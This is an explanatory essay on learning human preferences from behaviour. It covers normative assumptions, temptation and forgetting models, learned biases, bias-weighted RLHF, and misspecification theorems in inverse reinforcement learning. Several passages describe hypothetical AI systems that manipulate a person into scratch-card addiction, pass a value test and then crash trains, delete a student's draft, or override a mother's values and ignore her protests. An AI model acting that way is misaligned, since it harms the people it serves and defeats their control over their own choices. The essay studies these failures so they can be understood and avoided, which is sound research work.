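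In *Is my result wrong?*, Armstrong considers the objection and concludes that both sides are right. He thinks that people inherit a mental faculty for inferring other people's preferences, so it varies little from person to person. Two observers therefore reach similar conclusions about a third person, who tends to agree with them because she has used much the same faculty on herself. Humans can infer preferences from behaviour because they already share the normative assumptions they need.

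On this account, agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The commuter's friends may all think she is wasting her money because she is, or because they share a faculty that leads them to the same view. The faculty also works best in familiar situations. Armstrong expects it to fail for people who have radically altered their own minds and for AI systems.

A reader of the essay objected that the argument proves too much, because values may be like the files on a computer. Files don't appear in the laws of physics, and many different descriptions of the hardware would predict its behaviour equally well, but nobody concludes that computers have no files. The reader suggested defining values by assuming that people's actions serve their values better than most other possible actions would. This definition is sensible, but it is also a normative assumption, and it would give the wrong values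 for a smoker who lights up every morning and wishes he could stop.

Programmers rely on the shared faculty more often than they may realise. In Armstrong's example, a programmer trains a program to detect clickbait. She collects headlines that people will click on and then regret reading, and adjusts the program until its results look right. Each correction adds her own judgement about what readers really want, though she may think of it as debugging. Armstrong does not object, as long as the programmer remembers that other people may judge differently and that the program may fail on kinds of articles she never considered.

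### Looking inside the head

The theorem concerns behaviour, so a scientist might learn more by examining the brain. Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker game as an example where this would work. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She decides to stay in the game. If she wants his money, she is staying because her cards make her think she will probably win. But she might want Bob himself and hope to flatter him by losing, in which case she is staying because his confidence suggests to her that he probably has the tens. Both explanations fit her action, but her thoughts would be different, and someone who could read them would know which explanation was true.

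Someone reading a computer program can do this by checking whether it estimates Alice's chances from variables named "cards" or "Bob's behaviour". But brain cells aren't labelled, so the scientist would have to decide which activity represents a desire, a belief or a habit. In practice we would probably watch how Alice plays when she knows what Bob is holding. This works well among people because we already make the necessary assumptions about each other.

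Knowing exactly how an agent works can still leave open what it values. In an earlier essay on LessWrong, Armstrong describes an agent whose whole program is to keep pressing one button, and to switch to another whenever someone outside presses a third. Perhaps the agent likes the original button, and the outsider has overridden its wishes, as coercive brain surgery might. Perhaps it prefers the other button, and the outsider has freed it from something like a tiresome social obligation. Or the outsider may change which button it enjoys.

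One reader replied that, for a living creature, the switch counts as damage if it makes the creature less fit to survive and reproduce. This may be a useful rule, since brain injuries often do reduce fitness. But contraception also reduces how many children people have, and most people who use it would not say it has damaged their judgement.

### Language models and more capable AI

People have written a great deal about foolish decisions, and language models have learned from much of it. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) asked whether this writing could supply the assumptions needed to infer values from behaviour. On his optimistic view, a system would need only a few labelled examples to learn what "bias" and "preference" mean, and could then learn the rest from psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels.

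On his pessimistic view, preferences and biases are too entangled in the brain for a few labelled examples to separate them. Anchoring, for example, is formally very similar to a taste for one flavour over another, while racial prejudice and hindsight bias resemble neither. A system trained on those labels would go wrong whenever it reached a case that nobody had labelled. More text wouldn't necessarily fix this, because writing is also behaviour, and a system can predict every word of a dishonest politician's speech without identifying which parts to believe.

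Language models have since made the optimistic view more plausible. They can usually explain why it is a mistake to buy a lottery ticket because you overestimate the odds of winning, without having been given a formal definition of a mistake. This is consistent with the theorem, because the models learned from text in which people had already judged each other's choices. But it means that normative assumptions may be easier to supply than they seemed in 2017.

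A model trained on text learns what people say about mistakes, including their disagreements. If Americans blame a man's character for something that Indians attribute to his circumstances, the model can report both opinions, but someone still has to decide which one it should act on. A model may also fail to apply a general idea it has learned. For example, the models that Yechiam and Tarabeih tested seemed to mistake choosing the larger sum for preferring its currency.

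Armstrong argues that more intelligence alone would not enable an AI to recognise our mistakes. Even AIXI, a theoretical design for a perfect reasoner that no real computer could run, would misclassify photographs if someone gave it the wrong labels. More intelligence helps a system predict what the commuter will do, but the rival explanations of her behaviour all make the same predictions. Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people well and match experts, so he is most interested in what else we would need to know.

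Greater ability also makes a remaining error more dangerous. Cross and colleagues describe an AI that controls two switches on a railway. If both trains go straight on, people rate the result 0.9 out of 1. If one train turns, they rate it 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and if both turn, the trains crash and they rate it 0. Suppose the AI agrees with people about the first three outcomes but rates the crash 1. It would pass a test that allowed one disagreement in four, and would then steer the trains into each other. With 20 switches there are about a million possible settings, so a single disagreement in a million could be enough to cause a crash. Cross and colleagues prove only that such an AI could pass the test, not that training is likely to produce one. They also assume that the AI becomes ever better at getting what it values.

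A capable AI could also change the behaviour it is supposed to learn from. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it could have a reason to do this even if it is nearly certain of what someone values.

Suppose an AI is 99% sure what the commuter values. By those values, leaving her alone would score 10, and persuading her to devote her life to scratch cards would score 9. The AI gives the remaining 1% to an odd theory that her true values are whatever she wants after being persuaded. Scratch cards are so easy to supply that persuading her would score 1,000 on that theory. On average, persuading her scores 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 18.9, so the AI persuades her.

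The AI would have a reason to interfere even without the odd theory. Since the commuter makes mistakes, her own values would score higher if the AI took over her decisions and made them perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formal model doesn't yet include self-determination. To respect a person's wish to make her own choices, including buying lottery tickets, the AI would have to count that wish as one of her values rather than an error.

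## Building human errors into the learner's model

A learner has to assume something about how people choose, so its programmers may as well make that assumption realistic. Psychologists have described many of the mistakes people tend to make. Programmers can include the likely ones in the error model and have the learner infer a person's values and errors together.

Evans and colleagues built a learner that allows for two sorts of human error, false beliefs and temptation, and tested it on simulated people choosing where to eat.

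### A walk past the doughnut shop

Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop. When she reaches the shop, she goes in. Her tastes alone don't explain this, because she could have gone to another branch closer to where she started if she preferred doughnuts, or kept walking if she preferred the cafe.

Evans and colleagues explain her walk by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. A reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a higher k means a more impatient person. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 to her now, so she would rather have $100 today. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the 30th day comes, she takes the $100. Someone whose rewards lost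 the same percentage of their value each day would never change her mind in this way.

In the model, each restaurant has one value on arrival and another a step later. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to Alice on arrival and −6 a step later, when she feels sluggish. The cafe is worth 4 on arrival and 8 a step later. Without discounting, the cafe is worth 12 in total and the doughnut 4. Alice starts three steps from the doughnut shop and five from the cafe, and k is 1.

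| Where Alice is | Value of the doughnut | Value of the cafe |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.30 | 4/6 + 8/7 = 1.81 |
| Door of the doughnut shop | 10 − 6/2 = 7.00 | 4/3 + 8/4 = 3.33 |

Alice is a *naive* planner. When she sets out, she assumes she will still prefer the cafe once she reaches the shop, so she doesn't expect to be tempted.

Beth has the same tastes and impatience, but she is a *sophisticated* planner, meaning she predicts her own choices correctly. She knows that the short route would end in a doughnut, which is worth 1.30 to her now. A detour that avoids the shop and reaches the cafe in seven steps is worth 4/8 + 8/9, or 1.39, so she takes it.

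### Inferring values and errors together

The learner has to work backward from the walk to the person. It considers many possible people, each a combination of tastes, beliefs about which restaurants are open, a value of k, an amount of random noise, and a type (naive, sophisticated or free of discounting). The learner calculates how likely each possible person would be to take the observed walk, and raises or lowers that person's probability accordingly.

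Alice's walk is unlikely unless she is naive or acts very randomly. If she is naive, she must like the cafe more than doughnuts, or she wouldn't have headed for it. But she can't like it much more, or she would have resisted the doughnuts.

Beth's detour has another possible explanation, because it also passes a noodle shop. The shop is closed, but perhaps she didn't know that. The learner can't infer from one walk whether she was avoiding doughnuts or looking for noodles, but it can infer how her beliefs and tastes are connected. If she thought the noodle shop was open, she probably likes noodles, but if she knew it was closed, her walk is no evidence of whether she does.

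This kind of learner can conclude that a person prefers the option she chooses less often. Evans and colleagues gave it data on three walks by one person, two ending with doughnuts and one reaching the cafe by Beth's detour. It inferred a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe. A learner that didn't allow for temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts, and had to treat the detour as random noise.

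The detour matters so much because few people who wanted a doughnut would walk around a doughnut shop. Suppose a doughnut lover would take each of the two doughnut walks 90% of the time and the detour 2% of the time, while a cafe lover who is prone to temptation would take each doughnut walk 50% of the time and the detour 10% of the time. The probability of all three walks is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02, or 0.016, for the doughnut lover, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.025, for the cafe lover. If the two types were equally likely at first, the walker is now 61% likely to be the cafe lover.

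A probability of 0.59 is not much better than a coin toss. It also depends on what the programmers assume beforehand, and rises if they assume that people rarely act at random.

Imaginary people have no real preferences to check the learner's conclusions against, so Evans and colleagues compared the learner with human judges. They told 120 people that the walker knew all the facts, and showed them earlier walks that suggested the walker liked the cafe. These judges rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people saw one of the walks without this background and wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in this group, and the learner and the judges agreed on the three leading explanations.

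After seeing the three walks together, 27 of 50 judges (54%) thought the walker preferred the cafe. That is too close to half to show that most people would agree, but if the judges had only counted visits, nearly all of them would have chosen the doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human judgement for testing such learners, since judges can be wrong about what other people want.

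### Learning the errors from data

A handwritten list of human errors may leave out the one a person is making. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A learner that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys writing late into the night, and an AI system acting on this inference might delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

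Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the errors instead of listing them. Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and outputs the moves a person would make. Training can adjust the network to reproduce the person's moves when the rewards are known, or adjust the rewards to reproduce them when the network is fixed.

This can't work without further assumptions, because any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner can be anything. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person's reward function is known for some of the tasks, or that the person plans almost perfectly. In the first case, the learner uses the tasks with known rewards to learn the person's errors. In the second, the researchers first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, and then let training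 change both the network and the rewards to fit the person's moves.

They tested both versions on simulated walkers in small grid worlds where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One walker planned perfectly and five had a bias, such as overconfidence, short-sightedness or naive discounting. The other six were noisy versions of the first six. For each learner, the researchers calculated how much reward a perfect planner would collect using the rewards the learner had inferred.

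| What the learner assumes | Share of the possible reward, averaged over 12 walkers |
|---|---|
| The walker plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The walker is noisy-rational | 79.7% |
| The learner knows the rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| The walker plans almost perfectly | 86.4% |
| The walker plans the same way in every task, and nothing else | 2.6% |

The learner in the bottom row was the best at predicting moves, getting 72% of a perfect walker's moves right on new grids, compared with 62% for the learner that knew most of the rewards. This supports Christiano's argument that better predictions don't solve the problem. Together, the network and the rewards fitted the behaviour, but the rewards were worthless on their own.

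Learning the planner also reduced the reward, because a neural network plans only approximately. When the walker was perfect, an exact planning calculation led to 98% of the possible reward, compared with about 87% and 86% for the two learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. The learned planners compare better in the full results, where the exact calculation averaged only 72% over all twelve walkers because it did extremely badly with some of the noisy ones.

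We can rarely know exactly what someone wants, even in some tasks. In a podcast interview with Shah, Filan mentioned a trick from economics, paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they should be worth twice as much as one, however much the person cares about the prize. This would give the learner some known rewards, but only if people treat doubling a small chance as doubling its value, and Tversky and Kahneman's curve implies that they don't.

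Shah also told Filan that he had become more sympathetic to the noisy-rational model since writing the paper. The model gives every action some probability and makes better actions more likely, which he thought were the important features. But he still expected that using it would lead to systematic errors being interpreted as what people want.

### Why a known error can be informative

*Human irrationality* reports simulations in which a learner often inferred people's values better when they made mistakes than when they chose perfectly. The researchers gave each simulated person one of eight kinds of error, including short-sightedness, random noise and an exaggerated sense of control, and told the learner exactly which one. For seven of the eight kinds, there was at least one strength of error at which the learner did better than it could with a perfect chooser.

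One example is an optimist walking on a frozen lake. Some squares hold prizes worth up to 4 points, and falling into a hole loses 10 points. The ice is slippery, so one move in five goes sideways. The walker stands next to the hole, with one prize somewhere above her and another somewhere below. If she heads for either prize, she has a one in ten chance of slipping into the hole. If she steps directly away from the hole, she can't fall in.

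A perfect planner steps away from the hole whichever prize she prefers, so a learner can't infer her preference from that step. The optimist heads straight for the prize she values more. If the learner correctly models her as an optimist, it can infer which prize that is from her first step.

In the model, an optimist multiplies the true probability of each outcome by exp(ω × its value), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The strength of her optimism is ω, which is 3.16 in this example. The prize is worth 4 points and the hole −10, a difference of 14. Her optimism therefore makes the hole seem less likely, relative to the prize, by a factor of exp(44), which is more than a billion billion, so she walks as though the hole weren't there.

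Behaviour is evidence about values only if people with different values behave differently, and good planning can make them behave alike, as in the ice example. The researchers prove that in some situations a perfect chooser's behaviour reveals nothing about her reward function, while the behaviour of someone who makes certain mistakes reveals it completely.

Noisy-rational choices can provably be more informative than perfect ones. Someone who always picks the better of two options shows which is better, but not by how much. If she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value, how often she makes them shows the size of the gap.

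The researchers found the same pattern in a driving simulator, where a driver with one of four possible sets of priorities had to join a lane of traffic. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way whatever her priorities, so her driving gave the learner almost no information about them. When she planned only three steps ahead, she overtook by leaving the road if she cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. Her choice then gave the learner about as much information as ruling out two of the four sets.

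The researchers suggest that people might be trained to act short-sightedly when they show a robot what they want, though for driving this would be wise only in a simulator. The learner also has to know about the error. If it wrongly assumes that the person is noisy-rational, it can be worse off than if it had observed no one. The researchers simulated all the people, so it is not yet known whether anyone can describe a real person's errors precisely enough to help the learner.

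### Hard decisions reveal more than easy ones

Uncertainty can help a learner for a similar reason. Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, describe an official who must decide whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfectly accurate test shows she is healthy, any official will let her go. If she has symptoms and no test result, an official who cares most about public health may detain her, and one who cares most about freedom may not.

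They work this out for a doctor who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the chance of a heart attack is q, treatment has an average loss of c × (1 − q), and no treatment has an average loss of (1 − c) × q. Treatment is better when q is greater than c. An observer who knows each patient's chance can therefore find c from the value of q at which the doctor starts to treat. If she starts at 10%, she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

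Laidlaw and Russell also calculate how many decisions the observer needs to see. If patients' chances are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, 74 decisions are enough to locate the doctor's threshold to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. If a tenth as many patients are close to the threshold, the observer needs about 740 decisions, and if every case is clear-cut, no number is enough.

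The method can allow for some errors. For example, the doctor may be in a hurry and look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, it can calculate each patient's chance from those two measurements alone and look for the threshold as before. If it doesn't know what the doctor is ignoring, it may still find the threshold under extra mathematical conditions, but it needs to see many more decisions.

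The method doesn't allow for a doctor who misjudges the probabilities. Suppose she treats patients whose chance of a heart attack is 2% because she reacts to it as if it were 8%, which is roughly what Tversky and Kahneman's curve predicts. The observer will infer that she considers a missed heart attack 49 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the true figure is less than 12. Laidlaw and Russell leave such errors to future work.

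### People who forget

Some behaviour looks irrational only because the person has forgotten something. Someone who has lost her phone may search unlikely places because she misremembers where she last used it. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who act sensibly on what they remember, but whose memories fade.

The simulated user has to look at an object in a room, such as a ball, then walk down a corridor and turn towards the matching object. At every step, the user has a fixed chance of forgetting each sighting of the object. A user with perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the right place. With a 40% chance of forgetting, the user looks for longer before leaving, and with a 70% chance, it goes back to check. A user that immediately forgets everything guesses without looking.

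These habits let an observer estimate how forgetful the user is. After the observer had watched 100 steps, its estimate of the chance of forgetting was off by less than one percentage point on average. Zhu and colleagues then trained an AI assistant that could remind the user of what it had seen or, for a larger penalty, give directions. The assistant mostly left users with good memories alone. It gave reminders to moderately forgetful users and directions to the most forgetful, who would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

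The test was easy because Zhu and colleagues generated the behaviour from the same memory model that the observer used, and the observer already knew the layout and what the user wanted. Someone who opens every kitchen cupboard may have forgotten where the cups are, or may be looking for something else. An assistant for real people would have to consider both possibilities. Zhu and colleagues also accept that real memory is probably more complicated than their model.

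### People who are still learning what they like

A new user of a film service may watch documentaries and comedies before she discovers that she likes thrillers best. Her early choices are partly experiments, so a service that assumes they show what she likes will get her preferences wrong. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about someone like this from her choices alone, and the answer depends on how she learns.

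Suppose first that her average formal regret per film falls towards zero, so that she ends up watching almost nothing but her favourites. The service can then do nearly as well as she does by assuming that she likes best whatever she watched last. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that it may never find out how she ranks the rest. If she watches thrillers every night, she may dislike everything else, or she may like all films equally and have no reason to switch. The difference would matter if the service lost its thrillers and had to recommend something else.

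Now suppose she makes noisy-rational choices, using estimates of her own tastes that gradually become accurate. She keeps watching a few films of every kind, and the proportions come to reflect her true tastes. If β is 1 and she ends up watching 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries in every 100 films, a thriller is worth ln(60/30), or about 0.69, more to her than a comedy, and ln(60/10), or about 1.79, more than a documentary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on the average error in the service's estimates, which shrinks towards zero as the record grows if she learns fast enough and never abandons any kind of film. Her continuing mistakes therefore help the service learn how strong her preferences are, as they would in the ice example.

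Both results assume that the person choosing eventually works out what is best for her. Film viewers probably do, because they find out within two hours whether they liked a film. But the commuter could buy lottery tickets for the rest of her life and learn very little from her results about a 1 in 300 million chance of winning. The work is also purely mathematical so far, and some of the most useful guarantees for noisy-rational learners are still conjectures.

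### Trusting some ratings less than others

The same idea can be applied to the ratings that companies use to train chat models. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes asking a language model how likely each rating is to reflect a bias, then lowering β, the rationality parameter, for the ratings that seem biased.

A well-known puzzle illustrates the kind of human error that the learner's model needs to include. People are told that Linda studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, then asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second answer, but it can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

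For each rating, the method calculates:

β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k × (threshold − probability of bias)))

Here k controls how sharply β falls as the probability of bias rises, and is unrelated to the k in hyperbolic discounting. With a threshold of 0.5 and a k of 10, a rating that is 90% likely to be biased gets a β of about 0.02, and one that is 10% likely gets about 0.98. Because the method judges the rater's answer as well as the question, a rater who gets the Linda puzzle right keeps almost full influence.

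Suppose three raters out of four choose the feminist bank teller, which is the wrong answer. With β set to 1 for everyone, the reward model scores the wrong answer ln(3), or about 1.1, above the correct one. If the language model assigns a 90% probability of bias to each of the three ratings and 10% to the fourth, the reward model scores the correct answer about 3.6 above the wrong one. If the language model swaps these probabilities, the wrong answer scores about 5.8 above the correct one.

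The researchers tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases, one of 205 and the other of about 30,000. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the unbiased one. According to the paper, chat models trained with the adjusted β chose the unbiased answer significantly more often than models trained without it, and got no worse at unrelated tasks.

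This is useful if the language model can recognise mistakes, but in the Linda example it overruled three-quarters of the raters. The method therefore depends on what the language model classifies as a mistake. That is fairly safe for a probability puzzle, where the answer follows from arithmetic, but less safe when raters choose between a blunt reply and a kind one, because a preference for kindness may be either a bias or something they value.

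### Language models as error models

Even for textbook biases, the language models needed supervision. For the larger set of questions, the researchers used Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, and its judgements were backwards for some kinds of bias. They used 20 labelled examples of each kind to find out which judgements to reverse. A larger and newer model might not need this correction, but somebody would still have to check.

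An error model has to predict how often people will make mistakes, as well as recognise them. Language models may predict too few mistakes, since researchers found in 2024 that they overestimated how rational people are. The commuter buys a lottery ticket on 70 mornings in 100, but would buy one on only 30 if she understood the odds. If a language model predicted 30 purchases, a learner that relied on it would attribute the other 40 to a love of lottery tickets.

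Language models have improved a lot since 2024, so this result may not hold for the newest ones. The newer models in Kraishan's tests mostly had different biases from people, but a model could predict people's mistakes well without sharing them, just as a strong chess player can guess where a beginner will go wrong.

Researchers could test this with experiments like the one on loot boxes. They could tell a language model that a buyer wants only to end up with more coins, show it the lottery as the buyer saw it, and ask it to predict the buyer's bid. They would need to state the goal because an error model has to predict what someone with a given goal will do, and a model that predicts bids without knowing the goal is only imitating people.

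## What happens when the model of human error is wrong

No error model describes a real person exactly. Researchers call this mismatch misspecification. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values, programmers can make those values more accurate by improving the model. But if a slightly wrong model can lead to completely wrong values, a better model may be no safer. Researchers have proved results that seem to support both possibilities.

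### Three things a learner doesn't see

In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans write that a learner can easily be wrong about what a person could have done, what she knew, and what she was planning.

Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair takes a taxi to work every day because the station has no lift, although the train is much cheaper. If a learner's model treats the train as an option for him, the learner will infer that he strongly dislikes trains. A learner can also be wrong about what counts as an action. If someone attacks a pilot in the cockpit and the pilot hits back by reflex, software that labels actions in videos may record the movement as a punch. It is debatable whether a reflex shows anything about the pilot's values, and the learner can't tell from the video because it doesn't show what went on in his mind.

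A learner can just as easily be wrong about what people know or remember. If a woman keeps forgetting her password and resetting it, a learner that assumes she has a perfect memory may infer that she likes resetting passwords. Or a man may take a medicine that is widely known not to work. He may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want one of its side effects, and a helper should respond differently in each case.

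Long-term plans are also a problem, because a learner can predict almost all of a person's actions while missing the plan behind them. Suppose a student spends 99 days on dull exercises so that she can pass an exam on day 100. A learner that infers she enjoys dull exercises will be right on 99 of the 100 days. Another learner accounts for the exam but mispredicts her days off, so it is right on only 97. Choosing the more accurate learner would mean choosing the first, which would give her more dull exercises after the exam.

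One might object that the details of the student's behavior would reveal whether they study for the exam or for pleasure. For example, the student may skip topics that aren't on the exam, which someone studying for pleasure would have no reason to do. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but point out that understanding a mechanism doesn't always lead to better predictions. Linguists believe that sentences have a tree structure, yet language models built around such trees predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a sequence. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving priority to predictions closely tied to a person's goals. One such prediction is what the student will do on day 101.

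The learner may have no data from day 101. Many records are snapshots of different people at different times, and companies that track the same person for years mostly see what she does online. They may know that the student read Wikipedia every evening, but not that she passed the exam and got an internship.

Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a woman who has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last day. One learner assumed that she chose optimally, apart from random noise. After she had put the paper off for six days, this learner was very confident that it wasn't worth the effort to her. When she wrote it, the learner attributed all her behavior to noise and returned to roughly its original estimate. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care about the paper. An assistant that relied on the first learner might have cancelled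 the paper on day six.

### When a small error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how errors in the human model affect the inferred values. They measured the model's error with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities for each action differ from the person's real ones. They measured the error in the values by the squared distance between the numbers that define the inferred reward function and those that define the true one.

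Hong and colleagues first prove that a tiny error in the model can make the inferred values badly wrong. For example, a driver can turn the wheel to any angle, and the learner has a record of a few exact angles that she chose. Given her true values, she might be especially likely to choose angles within a very narrow range around each of these, and otherwise behave as the learner expects. The ranges are so narrow that they hardly affect her overall behaviour, so the learner's model is almost perfect. But every angle in the record falls within one of them. Someone who knew about the ranges would infer her true values, while the learner may infer very different ones. Hong and colleagues prove that for any record and any positive limit on the model's error, there is some possible person for whom the squared error in the learner's inferred values is more than half the largest possible.

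They think we are unlikely to meet such a person, because her quirks would have to match the exact angles in the record. They then prove a more hopeful result, which requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead her to prefer vanilla. Under this condition:

average squared error in the values ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the human model

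Here c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on values. If c is 2 and the model's error is 0.04, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. To halve this limit to 0.1, the programmers would have to cut the model's error by three quarters, to 0.01.

Damage that is proportional to the error can still be large. Suppose the learner is wrong about the person's discount factor, the number by which she multiplies a reward for each step she has to wait. Hong and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the model is at most a constant times the difference between the true and assumed discount factors. With five possible actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, this limit is about 11. That is nearly 300 times the 0.04 in the example above, so the guarantee is very weak here.

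In experiments with simulated people, however, a more accurate model of how they chose gave the learner a better estimate of what their goal was worth to them. The people crossed a small grid towards the goal, passing lava and a nearer stopping place worth 1 point. Some were short-sighted, and others underestimated how often they would slip.

Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, and the learner had to infer where the pad was from how the imitation flew. They then gradually changed the learner's model of the pilot from a near-perfect one to the imitation itself. The learner's estimates improved as its model became more accurate, and small errors in the model never led to a terrible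 estimate.

These tests were fairly easy because the learner already knew everything about each task except one number. A learner that had to work out everything a person cares about could go wrong in many more ways.

### Which wrong assumptions a learner can survive

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which mistakes in the error model are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. They counted a mistake as harmless under one standard if the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one, and under a stricter standard if the two functions rank all policies in the same order. The table gives their results for a learner that knows the person's discount factor and what follows from each action.

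| What the learner assumes | When it finds the best policies | When it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People choose perfectly | Only if they really do | No guarantee, even if they do |
| People are noisy-rational | If they choose the best option most often in every situation | If they are noisy-rational, even if the learner has the wrong β |

The noisy-rational learner can therefore identify the best option despite many strange patterns of error, as long as the person chooses that option more often than any other. The commuter does not meet this condition, because she buys a lottery ticket on 70 mornings in 100 although she would be better off keeping the money. If she bought one on only 45 mornings, the learner would correctly infer that she is better off without it, whatever caused the purchases.

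A learner that finds the best option may still rank the others wrongly. Suppose a man takes tea from a machine on 50 mornings, coffee on 30 and juice on 20. He likes tea best and juice second, but the coffee button is easier to reach. The learner will correctly give him tea, but when the tea runs out it will give him coffee instead of the juice he prefers.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 they rank all policies in the same order, at 1 they rank them in the opposite order, and at about 0.5 they are nearly unrelated. If the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, there is no guarantee that the distance between the reward function it infers and the true one will be below 0.5.

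Suppose a woman can walk straight home or go by way of a cafe. Take any reward function, add 90 points for walking to the cafe, and subtract 100 for walking home from it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.90, the later loss counts as 90 and cancels the gain, so a learner that assumes 0.90 can't tell the new function from the old one. If her discount factor is really 0.91, the loss counts as 91, and the detour is one point worse under the new function. If the changes are 9,000 and 10,000 points instead, the detour is 100 points worse, which may outweigh everything else she cares about.

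It is just as serious for the learner to be wrong about what a person expects an action to do. On ice, a walker who steps to the right may go straight or slide diagonally to either side, and the three outcomes are equally likely. One reward function gives 1 point for each outcome. Another subtracts 1 point for going straight and gives 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point, and with matching values for the other directions they lead to the same behaviour on ice. If the learner thinks the walker expects dry ground, where a step always goes straight, it will infer that she likes going straight to the right, although she may dislike it. The commuter's false idea of the odds could mislead a learner in the same way.

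Mistakes about which options a person has, like assuming the man in the wheelchair could take the train, can also do great harm. Skalse and Abate cite *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) as showing that such mistakes are sometimes catastrophic.

Even a tiny change in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred values. If β is 1 and someone values tea 0.01 more than coffee, she will choose tea 50.25% of the time. If she values coffee 0.01 more, she will choose tea 49.75% of the time, so a change of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the ranking. Skalse and Abate aren't very worried about people who are this close to indifferent. But they prove that the problem remains even if the learner considers only large reward functions, because a large function may consist mostly of rewards that cancel out, like those for the cafe.

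### Whether the two results conflict

Both sets of theorems can be true. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which rules out the cafe example, where many functions fit equally well. In their grid experiment, the learner started with the true value of the stopping place, so it couldn't have added thousands of points there. Skalse and Abate consider every possible reward function, so a single bad case breaks their guarantee. They accept that programmers might avoid some of these failures by excluding unlikely reward functions, but the programmers would have to be sure they weren't excluding the true one.

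The two groups also measure success differently. If tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee and the learner thinks it is worth 0.01 less, the squared error is only 0.0004, but the ranking is backwards. This hardly matters when choosing one drink, but it matters more if someone uses the inferred values elsewhere. Hong and colleagues say they can't put an upper limit on the loss in an unknown environment, because some environments greatly magnify small errors.

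Researchers disagree about how far to trust the hopeful result. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody has shown whether strong log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where it fails, and they warn that someone who wrongly relied on their guarantee could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

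The hopeful result is probably the better guide for a task like finding the landing pad, where programmers can list in advance everything the player might want. Nobody can write such a list for a person's values as a whole. There, the pessimistic theorems imply that an accurate model of human error isn't enough to show that a learner will succeed, though they don't prove that it will usually fail.

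### Preserving a mistake or overriding a value

A learner can mistake an error for a value, as when it concludes that the commuter enjoys lottery tickets for their own sake. It can also mistake a value for an error. Suppose a mother devotes much of her time and money to a disabled child. The learner might infer that her real goal is to pass on her genes and that she is pursuing it badly. It would then try to help her by moving money from that child to her other children.

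Mistaking errors for values is arguably much less dangerous than the reverse. At the extreme, a system that treats everything people do as an expression of their values will try to behave as they do. It will repeat their mistakes but do little that they wouldn't have done anyway. A system that treats the mother's care as a mistake could do things that almost no parent would do. It could also ignore her protests by attributing them to the same mistake.

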